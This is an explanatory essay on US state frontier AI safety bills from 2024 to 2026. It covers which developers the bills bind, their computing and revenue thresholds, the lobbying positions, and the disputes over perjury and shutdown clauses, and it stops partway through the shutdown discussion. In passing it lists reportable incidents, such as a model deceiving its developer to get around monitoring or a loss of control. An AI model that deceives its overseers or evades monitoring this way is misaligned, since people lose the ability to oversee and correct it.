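# Opposition to state AI safety bills and the question of who is affected

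## The bills, the two sides, and three ways to be affected

A frontier AI safety bill is a proposed law that puts duties on the companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence models. It aims to prevent disasters, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. In the United States, these laws have so far come from the states. California and New York enacted them in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. Such bills are rare. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted a dozen in nine states in 2025, compared with 320 bills on deepfakes and 1,102 on AI overall. Yet Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, judged that no state effort on AI had caused as much controversy as California's SB 1047, the bill that started the present dispute. Developers, investors, unions and researchers have all taken sides,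 and people on both sides claim to speak for those the bills affect.

### What the bills require

The core duty is to write, publish and follow a safety plan. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, is a useful example because it contains nearly everything in the other enacted laws. Its heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains models above a set computing threshold and takes in more than $500 million a year. Such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what safeguards it applies if so. The framework also covers how the company protects the model's weights (the trained numbers needed to run a copy) and how it manages models that it uses only in-house.

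The company chooses most of what goes into its framework, but the law then requires it to comply with that framework, review it every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It also may not make materially false statements about its compliance.

Frontier developers must also produce a transparency report for each new model. For smaller developers, this is a short document listing the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments.

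A frontier developer must also notify the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general of a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Examples include losing control of a model and someone being injured as a result, or a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Residents will see little of this, because the act exempts the reports from the state's freedom-of-information law. From 2029, the agency will send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information.

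Whistleblower provisions bar a company from punishing staff who report concerns. The summary in LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *IL SB0315*, lists protections and internal reporting channels for "covered employees". The act defines them as the people who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

The bills differ most on audits. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the company did what the act and its own framework require, which is narrower than checking whether the model is safe. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, conceded in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a company could follow its plan fully and still release something dangerous.

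Bills can also change who pays when a model does harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" against critical harms and let the attorney general sue for damages. A separate proposal in the Illinois General Assembly would instead have shielded developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol. SB 315 does neither; only the attorney general can enforce it, through civil penalties, and private citizens gain no right to sue.

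Published safety plans are now common ground between the two sides. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks and cites further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

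### Five bills from 2024 to 2026

| Bill | Sponsor | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Sen. Scott Wiener (D) | Safety protocol; reasonable care against critical harms; ability to shut a model down; yearly outside audit; incident reports; whistleblower protection | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Sen. Scott Wiener (D) | Published framework; transparency reports; incident reports; whistleblower protection | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
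| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Assemblymember Alex Bores (D) | Published framework; transparency reports; incident reports | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025; in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen (D); in the House, Rep. Daniel Didech (D) | Duties close to SB 53's, plus a yearly independent audit | Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026; duties begin in 2027 and 2028 |
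| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Rep. Doug Fiefia (R) | Public safety and child-protection plans; risk summaries; incident reports; whistleblower protection; civil penalties | Died in the House without a final vote |

The big change came between the first two rows. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, complaining that it applied only to the largest models, and announced a board of expert advisers the same day. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) published its report the following June, and SB 53 became law three months later. SB 53 has no shutdown or audit requirement, and MultiState called it "largely a transparency law". So when someone cites an argument against "the California AI bill", it matters which bill they mean.

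DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three enacted laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit. The law firms' alerts and the press disagree on some details. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no counterpart to the audit in New York, whereas Dougherty reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says all three laws protect whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date for the Illinois protections, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) gives January 2028. For a vote or a news story, the statutes are the better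 source on these details.

Unlike the other bills, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), or HB 286, combines catastrophe provisions with duties concerning children. These duties apply to chatbots that have at least a million monthly users and that minors are likely to use. They widened the bill's appeal, which makes it hard to tell whether its supporters favor the catastrophe rules in particular.

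### How a bill moves, and where outsiders can push

A state bill normally has to pass a committee and then the full membership in each chamber before the governor signs or vetoes it. According to LegiScan, the Senate received SB 315 in January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech", apparently as a placeholder, and the bill lay idle from April 2025 to May 2026. It then went through most of the process in just over two weeks. Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments on 11 May, and the Senate passed the amended bill 52–5 on 21 May. A House committee approved it 12–0 on 26 May, and the full House passed it 110–0 the next day.

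Groups already involved in the bill had sixteen days between the first amendment and the last floor vote to seek changes. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that lawmakers changed the text to meet concerns from Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The changes spelled out who may act as an auditor, what an audit should contain and how to protect company secrets. A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected in testimony that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them, but legislators kept the audit. Didech said that House staff and a working group had looked into whether enough firms could do such work and were comfortable with the answer.

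Outside groups can also get involved earlier, when a bill is being drafted. In California, an organisation may formally "sponsor" a bill that a legislator carries. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth movement; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers. This comes from the blog Astral Codex Ten, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill for its account of the fight and does not claim to be neutral.

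Opponents can also wait for a bill to reach the governor. The California Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32–1 in May 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). By August, after months of lobbying, the final votes were 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. Those margins were still comfortable, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, the investor Ron Conway, a major Newsom donor, apparently lobbied for the veto, but what moved Newsom is guesswork. New York's governor can also ask for amendments to a bill that has already passed. MultiState predicted in October 2025 that Governor Hochul might use this power to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53.

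Utah's HB 286 stalled after the White House opposed it in a one-sentence memo. The bill had won a unanimous committee vote and the endorsement of the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), was issued by the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs on 12 February 2026. It calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but mentions none of the bill's provisions. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) broke the story three days later. Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means to set it aside on the floor calendar, and members never took a final vote. The timing makes the White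 House's influence very likely, but without a final roll call, nobody can say how many Utah representatives would have voted no.

### Who has taken which side

In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which would have had to comply with SB 1047, opposed it, as did various industry associations. OpenAI argued that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. Two investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator, led the public campaign against the bill. In an open letter, Andreessen Horowitz warned of a chilling effect on investment and on "the small business entrepreneurship that makes California what it is today". Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, both Democrats in California's congressional delegation, also opposed the bill.

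The supporters were just as mixed. SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, backed the bill, as did Elon Musk and his company xAI. Dean Ball, a policy writer who hoped for a compromise on narrower bills, complained that some of the actors who signed on did not believe in catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. That may be true of some, since people can support a bill without sharing its author's reason for it.

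Researchers were also divided over SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, supported it, and Bengio called it a bare minimum. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, opposed it, and so did Andrew Ng, formerly of Google Brain, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Li argued that developers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to shut down, and that academic research would suffer most. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, liked the aim of accountability but thought the drafters had overlooked models trained by public bodies and groups of researchers.

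Each side tried to discount the other's backers. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, wrote "EA just doing EA things" in response to a list of supporting organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement very concerned with AI risk. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill whatever it contained. Supporters pointed out that Li had founded a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Hendrycks's own centre had funding from Open Philanthropy, a large donor to effective altruist causes, and he advised xAI. It is fair to disclose these ties, but they have no bearing on whether Li was right about shutdowns or Hendrycks about risk.

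Positions have changed since then, and Anthropic's changed first. In June 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the regulation in SB 1047 was premature. The company then proposed amendments, lawmakers adopted some of them, and Anthropic gave the bill measured support before the veto. By 2026 it fully supported SB 315, and it sent representatives to the signing.

OpenAI changed its position more, endorsing SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the Illinois House voted, it released a governance framework designed around the three states' requirements. In September 2026 both companies backed two more California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern outside verification and auditing of AI. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

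OpenAI's position changed, but so did the bills. It opposed a bill with a shutdown requirement and a broad duty of care, and supported one based on publication and audits. It has preferred federal action throughout. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was well placed to lead, and that aligned state laws could set a national direction in the meantime.

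Others have changed their positions less, or not visibly. Dougherty's account of SB 315 doesn't place Google or Meta on either side. TechNet fought the audit. Andreessen Horowitz kept up its opposition after SB 1047 with a constitutional argument. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the firm, argues that proposals in California and New York would impose costs far beyond those states' borders.

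Party is a poor guide to who supports or opposes these bills. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, and a Republican wrote HB 286. In Illinois, only five senators, all Republicans, voted against SB 315. *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, presents that near-unanimous vote as a sign that members of the president's party would work with Democrats on AI despite his warnings to the states.

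Being from out of state also doesn't distinguish supporters from opponents. SB 1047 was mostly a dispute within California, since the big developers and investors on both sides are California companies. In Illinois, two San Francisco companies supported a bill that a national trade group complained about. The most effective outsider was the White House, which intervened in Utah.

### Bound, burdened or protected

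"Affected" has at least three meanings in these arguments, and people slide between them.

A law *binds* those who have duties under it. SB 315 binds OpenAI, even though the company is headquartered in California. According to Mondaq, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is based.

A law *burdens* those who have no duties under it but face extra work or expense because of it. For example, SB 315 requires nothing of an Illinois company that buys access to a frontier model to handle its paperwork. But the National Law Review expects the new audits and disclosure rules to reshape vendor contracts, procurement checks and incident planning, which would create work for the company's staff. The size of such burdens is an empirical question, but in 2024 both sides mostly made claims about it without evidence.

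A law *protects* those who face less risk because of it. The Illinois act defines catastrophic risk by the number of people killed or seriously hurt, or by the value of property lost, and sets no requirement about where those people or that property must be. The act's purpose therefore covers a resident of Indiana who would have caught an engineered disease as much as it covers a resident of Chicago. Whether she is safer depends on whether the law works, which its critics dispute.

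Under the first meaning, the affected public is a handful of companies and includes no voters. Under the second, it includes business customers, university labs and startups, many of them in other states. Under the third, it could be nearly everyone, including people abroad. One person can belong to more than one group. A startup founder in Chicago, for example, belongs to two if she pays more for a model and is also less likely to die in an attack.

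The two camps' public claims concern different groups of people, so they could all be accurate at once. Andreessen Horowitz's letter about small business concerned people SB 1047 would burden. Perault and Ramaswamy's argument was also about burdened people, but ones who live in other states. At the SB 315 signing, Pritzker spoke for the people the bill is meant to protect when he accused "a handful of actors" of pushing costs onto ordinary people. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, the announcement of HB 286, put support at 90% of Utah voters, which is a claim about constituents (the people an official represents), however the bill would affect them.

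Someone who counts a Texas startup as affected because a California law raises its expenses has no obvious reason to ignore a Texas family whom the same law makes safer. Likewise, a supporter who invokes the safety of all Americans has to count the costs to all Americans. This matters because Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states with frontier laws hold about 20% of the country's population and 40% of its AI market. If the companies treat those laws as a national standard, most of the people affected will have had no vote on them.

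### An order for checking claims

It makes sense to begin with the disputes that are easiest to settle. Anyone can see whom a bill binds by reading its definitions. The next question is what the bill punishes, and whether that matches the harm its supporters describe. After that come the costs, including the warnings about departing companies and about China, which require estimates as well as the bill's text. The next disputes are whether Congress or the states should act, and how far a state may go when its law burdens people elsewhere. Whose interests ought to count is a matter of principle that no statute or cost estimate can decide. Letters, donations and polls belong at the end, because an official can't say what a thousand signatures are worth until she knows which people she was trying to hear from.

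## Which developers a bill binds

When someone warns that a bill will hit startups, the first thing to check is whether startups would have any duties under it. That depends on the definitions near the top of the bill, which name the kind of company that has duties, usually a "developer", and list the conditions that make a company one. Conditions joined by "and" cover fewer companies than the same conditions joined by "or", because a company has to meet all of them instead of just one.

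### Computing power, training cost and revenue

All the bills compared here start from computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The main threshold is 10^26 operations. Senator Wiener defended that figure in a July 2024 letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, addressed to the two investors who led the campaign against SB 1047. He wrote that no publicly released model had yet reached the threshold, and that testers had already checked the released models for highly hazardous capabilities.

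SB 1047 used a cost threshold as well as a computing threshold, and it applied regardless of a company's revenue. Under the final text, held in the policy archive AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a company qualified as a developer if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also qualified if it fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Developers had to calculate the cost at average cloud prices, so a company could not avoid the threshold by using its own cheaper chips.

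SB 53 dropped the training-cost threshold and added one based on revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, regardless of what the training cost. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a large frontier developer and has the full set of duties. Affiliates' revenue is included, so a small lab inside a technology giant counts as large. The computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in its original run can still pass the threshold afterwards.

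New York has used both designs. The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 applied to "large developers". According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, these were companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A model counted as "frontier" if it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, or if its developer spent more than $5 million "distilling" it from a frontier model, which means training it on the larger model or its output. In 2026 New York replaced these definitions with California's through an amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly used the same numbers in SB 315.

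| Text | Computing power | Training cost | Revenue | How the conditions combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (2024) | Over 10^26, or at least 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Over $100 million, or over $10 million for fine-tuning | No condition | Computing **and** cost, by either route |
| RAISE as passed (2025) | Over 10^26, or distillation from a frontier model | Over $100 million, or over $5 million for distillation; also over $100 million in total | No condition | Computing **and** cost, **or** distillation **and** cost; in both cases **and** total spending |
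| SB 53 (2025), RAISE as amended (2026), Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Over 10^26 | No condition | Over $500 million, for large developers only | Computing alone for the lighter duties; computing **and** revenue for the full set |

The 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act narrowed the class of large developers, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, but it also created a lower tier. A company that spent $80 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations had no duties under the act as passed. From January 2027, it will have to provide a short transparency report for each new model, report incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The main civil penalties in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what happens to a small developer that doesn't provide its report.

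### The dispute over startups

Wiener's July letter described SB 1047 as covering "only large labs, not startups". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered him on 2 August.

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, citing as evidence that many of them, including several in its own portfolio, had raised well over that sum. But a startup that has raised $300 million also pays staff, buys data, runs experiments and serves customers, and it may train several models. SB 1047 counted only the computing for a single model. The firm had some reason to treat money raised as close to training cost, since it cited reporting that well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing. Even so, in its argument about thresholds it named no startup that had spent $100 million on a single model. For the bill to cover a model, its training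 also had to use 10^26 operations, a level that no released model had reached, according to Wiener.

The investors' point about fine-tuning was better. Wiener had told them that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, but the bill's text at the time also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. A California State Assembly committee analysis confirms this. Lawmakers added the $10 million condition later in August, so the investors' complaint, or one like it, had some effect on the bill.

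That amendment mattered more for the future than for 2024. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, three times the new $10 million minimum. The minimum starts to exempt developers who fine-tune models at that scale only if the price of computing falls by at least two-thirds.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Its reason was that the bill set no minimum for "covered model derivatives", a term that took in even unmodified copies. This doesn't follow. In the final text a person becomes a developer only by training a covered model or by fine-tuning one above the threshold, and the duties concerning derivatives fall on developers. A startup that lightly adapts someone else's model has made a derivative without becoming a developer. (Whether those duties would have discouraged companies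 from releasing models for others to adapt is a separate argument.)

Finally, the firm argued that a threshold only the largest companies could reach in 2024 would soon cover many startups, because the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, GPT-4); sixteen months earlier there had been none. It also cited the export controls of the 1990s, which covered "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone.

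The count of three is wrong because it uses the 3 × 10^25 threshold, which applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these models from scratch, so the 10^26 threshold applied instead. The worry about growth doesn't depend on that count and should be tested properly.

Wiener's shorthand, "not startups," was also imprecise. It was a reasonable prediction about 2024, but SB 1047 had no exemption for startups and no test of a company's age or size. A two-year-old company that spent $120 million training one model with more than 10^26 operations would have been a developer under the bill, even if it had never sold anything.

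### What growth does to each threshold

Take a developer whose largest model used 3 × 10^25 operations, and suppose its computing power grows at the full 4.1 times a year. It reaches 10^26 after *t* years, where

3 × 10^25 × 4.1^*t* = 10^26, so *t* = ln(3.33) / ln(4.1) ≈ 0.85.

After about ten months, the company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315. On computing power alone, Andreessen Horowitz was right that the threshold soon covers smaller companies.

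A cost condition changes the result by an amount that depends on the company. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million today and computing gets 30% cheaper each year (both figures are invented). The ten-month model costs about $74 million, which is below SB 1047's minimum. If the company keeps growing at the same pace, its training cost passes $100 million after about fourteen months, with a model of 1.5 × 10^26 operations. For a company that keeps up with the trend, the cost condition therefore delays the bill's application by less than four months.

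But to keep up, that company has to raise its spending on a single model from $30 million to $100 million in little over a year. A startup that never spends more than $30 million on a model and relies on falling prices would increase its computing power by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so it would need more than three years to reach 10^26. Even then, SB 1047 would not have applied, because the model would still cost $30 million. SB 53 would make the startup a frontier developer with the lighter duties.

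The comparison with supercomputers doesn't hold for a bill that sets a dollar minimum as well as a limit in operations. A limit in operations alone eventually covers ordinary machines, as the export controls would have, but a dollar minimum exempts a model once it becomes cheap to train.

Revenue usually grows more slowly than computing power. A startup with $40 million in revenue that doubles it every year needs over three and a half years to pass $500 million. This protects startups, but a company with billions from investors and few sales could train the world's most powerful model and still have only the lighter duties. California's legislators seem to have known that size is an imperfect guide to danger. They wrote in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed then.

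The thresholds that determine which developers a bill binds can also change. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its computing thresholds from 2027, but not its dollar minimums. Andreessen Horowitz criticised this power as unchecked discretion. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only recommends each year whether to update the definitions, and the legislature decides.

### Four invented developers

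The differences are easier to see with cases. All the figures below are made up, and they assume that 10^26 operations cost $60 million.

- A **large laboratory** trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, for $300 million. Its yearly revenue is $10 billion.
- A **well-funded startup** has raised $600 million. It trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, for $90 million, and has $40 million in revenue.
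- A **fine-tuning firm** downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It adds 10^24 operations of its own, for $600,000.
- A **private university** in New York trains a research model from scratch with 10^24 operations, also for $600,000.

| | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
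|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Bound | Bound | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| Well-funded startup | Not bound | Not bound | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| Fine-tuning firm | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound | Probably not bound |
| University | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |

Investors fought SB 1047 as a threat to startups, but it would not have bound this startup. The milder laws that came later do. The $600 million the startup has raised makes no difference under any of these measures, but the price of computing does. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, the same model would cost $105 million, and the startup would have had the same duties as the large laboratory under SB 1047 and under RAISE as passed.

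The fine-tuning firm sells a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It still isn't a frontier developer in California or New York, because the definition in those states depends on how much computing power the person "has used, or intends to use". Illinois lawmakers left that phrase out. Their wording most naturally means the same thing, but it leaves a lawyer more room to argue otherwise. If the firm had spent $18 million to add 3 × 10^25 operations, SB 1047 would have bound it, but the current California and New York laws still would not.

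Under the RAISE Act as passed, a firm that spent $6 million training a small model on a frontier model's output would not have been a large developer if its total spending was well below $100 million. The small model would still have counted as a frontier model, because it exceeded the bill's $5 million threshold for distilled models.

None of the bills binds the university, because its model is small. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the result would depend on the bill. The amended RAISE Act exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York, and the act as passed had a similar exemption. The definitions in SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 315 have no such exemption. SB 1047 and SB 315 do limit a "person" to individuals and nongovernmental bodies, which seems to exclude state universities but include private ones. A private university that trained such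 a model and had $2 billion in yearly revenue would then be a large frontier developer in Illinois, though probably no one intended that.

### How many models, and which companies

Most published counts are of models rather than developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at "a few" in 2025 and projected more than 200 by 2030. In a 2026 alert on the Illinois law, the law firm Crowell & Moring still found only a handful and cited a projection of about 30 by 2027. These numbers are uncertain because developers often don't publish how much computing power they used. In those cases Epoch AI estimates it, sometimes from a model's benchmark scores.

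In another, larger count, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The threshold in the state laws is ten times higher, so many of the 33 may fall outside them.

None of these figures is a count of companies, and one company can train several models, so there are probably fewer developers than models above 10^26. The number of developers that also have more than $500 million in revenue can only be the same or smaller. Epoch AI's projection suggests that the lower tier will grow, and its researchers warn that a computing threshold could become hard to operate within a few years. The revenue condition should slow growth in the number of developers subject to the heaviest duties.

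JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the developers that SB 315 regulates. SB 1047 would also have covered Google and Meta. New York and Illinois both require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements, and both states must publish lists of those that have filed. The Illinois requirement begins on 1 January 2027, the day New York's amended act takes effect. The lists won't include developers in the lower tier, so they won't show how many startups have duties.

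### Old drafts and indirect effects

Some claims about coverage were true when first made but became outdated as the bills changed. In 2025 a California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue condition to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Lawmakers then raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis. A company with $200 million in revenue would have been a large developer under the earlier draft but is not one under the law. In an early New York State Senate print of the RAISE bill, the definition of a large developer included a $5 million cost condition for the developer's frontier model. The legislature removed the condition from that definition before passage.

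Even a source about an enacted law can be out of date. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* gives the definition with the $100 million training cost, a definition that the 2026 amendment replaced. For New York, the safest text is the one in the state's statute book, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, LegiScan's bill history shows no House amendments, so the version the Senate passed should match the one Governor Pritzker signed.

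The other common mistake is to assume that a bill binds every company it burdens. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that companies which only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. This includes many startups. The law may still affect them through vendor checks, as Falcon Rappaport & Berkman point out.

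Supporters sometimes make the reverse mistake and assume that a bill doesn't affect companies it doesn't bind. Andreessen Horowitz warned in its letter that startups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if the attorney general made the developer shut it down. A founder in that position could have lost her product even though she had no duties under SB 1047. Wiener's assurance that the bill didn't cover startups did not address that risk.

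## What the bills punish, and whether they aim at the right target

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 warned of consequences including prison for developers and a "kill switch" that would end open-source AI. These claims rested on clauses that legislators rewrote during the summer, so assessing a claim requires checking its date as well as its wording. An Assembly committee reworked the bill in June, the investors and Senator Wiener exchanged letters in July and August, and Wiener announced major amendments on 15 August, two weeks before the final votes.

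The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Governor Newsom allowed civil penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $150 million of computing power to train, the limits would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for later ones. The attorney general could collect these penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. He could also seek damages and court orders.

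Penalties under SB 1047 did not depend on harm until the bill was amended in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, lists this change. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) calls it the most significant amendment and says it greatly reduced the bill's power to protect people.

In his July letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener had written as if the condition were already in the bill, saying that the attorney general could sue only if a developer skipped its precautions and a catastrophe followed. That was wrong about the July text and not quite accurate for the final one. Under the final text, a single injury could have been enough for a penalty, and the clause on court orders didn't mention harm, although Calvin notes that California courts grant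 such orders only against a threat of irreparable injury.

### The prison claim

Y Combinator wrote in its letter against the bill that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This claim was based on a clause that required developers to certify each year that they were complying with the bill. In the mid-2024 version in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, they had to certify this under penalty of perjury. The certification had to describe the critical harms a model might reasonably cause and the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

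Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. An honest mistake or a wrong prediction about what a model will do is not perjury.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that the standard in California is "willfulness", which the firm explained as a willingness to commit the act plus knowledge of the facts. Officers would have to swear to matters of judgment, such as how large a harm might be, and might then face prosecution for leaving out a dire consequence, however unlikely.

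Despite this reply, Y Combinator's claim was wrong even about the bill's text at the time. If the crime requires knowledge of the facts, an officer who never thought of a particular misuse hasn't committed perjury. Brookings quotes the California test, under which the defendant must have stated that information was true while knowing it was false. An officer who had seen an alarming test result and certified the opposite could have gone to prison for lying.

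Wiener also overstated his case when he wrote that criminal exposure "simply does not exist in the bill". The bill did create some, though it was narrow. His next paragraph said that criminal liability was limited to people who intentionally lie to the government.

Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument, that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, making the certifications less informative. The firm cited a study of financial disclosures in which analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain volume. This objection doesn't depend on the definition of perjury. Brookings also mentions a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause, though it notes that perjury charges are rare and convictions rarer.

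The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. According to Brookings, California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government replaced it. The final text still required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement containing much the same assessments, so the incentive to pad the list of risks probably survived. But the threat of prison had been gone for about six weeks when Newsom vetoed the bill, so anyone still citing it then was describing an earlier version.

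In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the related claim that developers would have to show that their models "can't possibly be used" for the hazardous purposes in the bill. The bill at that point required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Andreessen Horowitz's August letter complained, more fairly, that the bill defined the phrase only by what it did not mean.

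Legislators then replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. They also listed what a court should consider, including how good a developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' protocols. Brookings thinks the change made the law more predictable and probably less strict.

### Shutting down a model that others have copied

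SB 1047 required that, before training a covered model, a developer be able to carry out a "full shutdown." A developer can easily do this for a model that runs only on its own computers, but it's impossible for an open-weight model once other people have downloaded the parameters.

In remarks about academic research quoted by CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the California Chamber of Commerce, Fei-Fei Li said that this kill switch requirement would further discourage students and researchers who already have far less data and computing power than the big companies. Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that no entrepreneur would want to build on a system "if the developer could pull the plug at any time" (Lofgren, 2024).

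Four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told her that she had misdescribed the bill. He said the text clearly required a developer to be able to shut down a model only while the developer possessed it, and that this duty ended once the developer released the parameters.

That was his intention, but the text was not yet clear. Three versions of the clause help to explain the confusion:

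- Early in June, legislators added an exemption for models that anyone could obtain under an open licence, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*.
- The version that a California State Assembly committee considered on 18 June defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The words about control applied only to the derivatives.
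- The final text applied them to the model as well.

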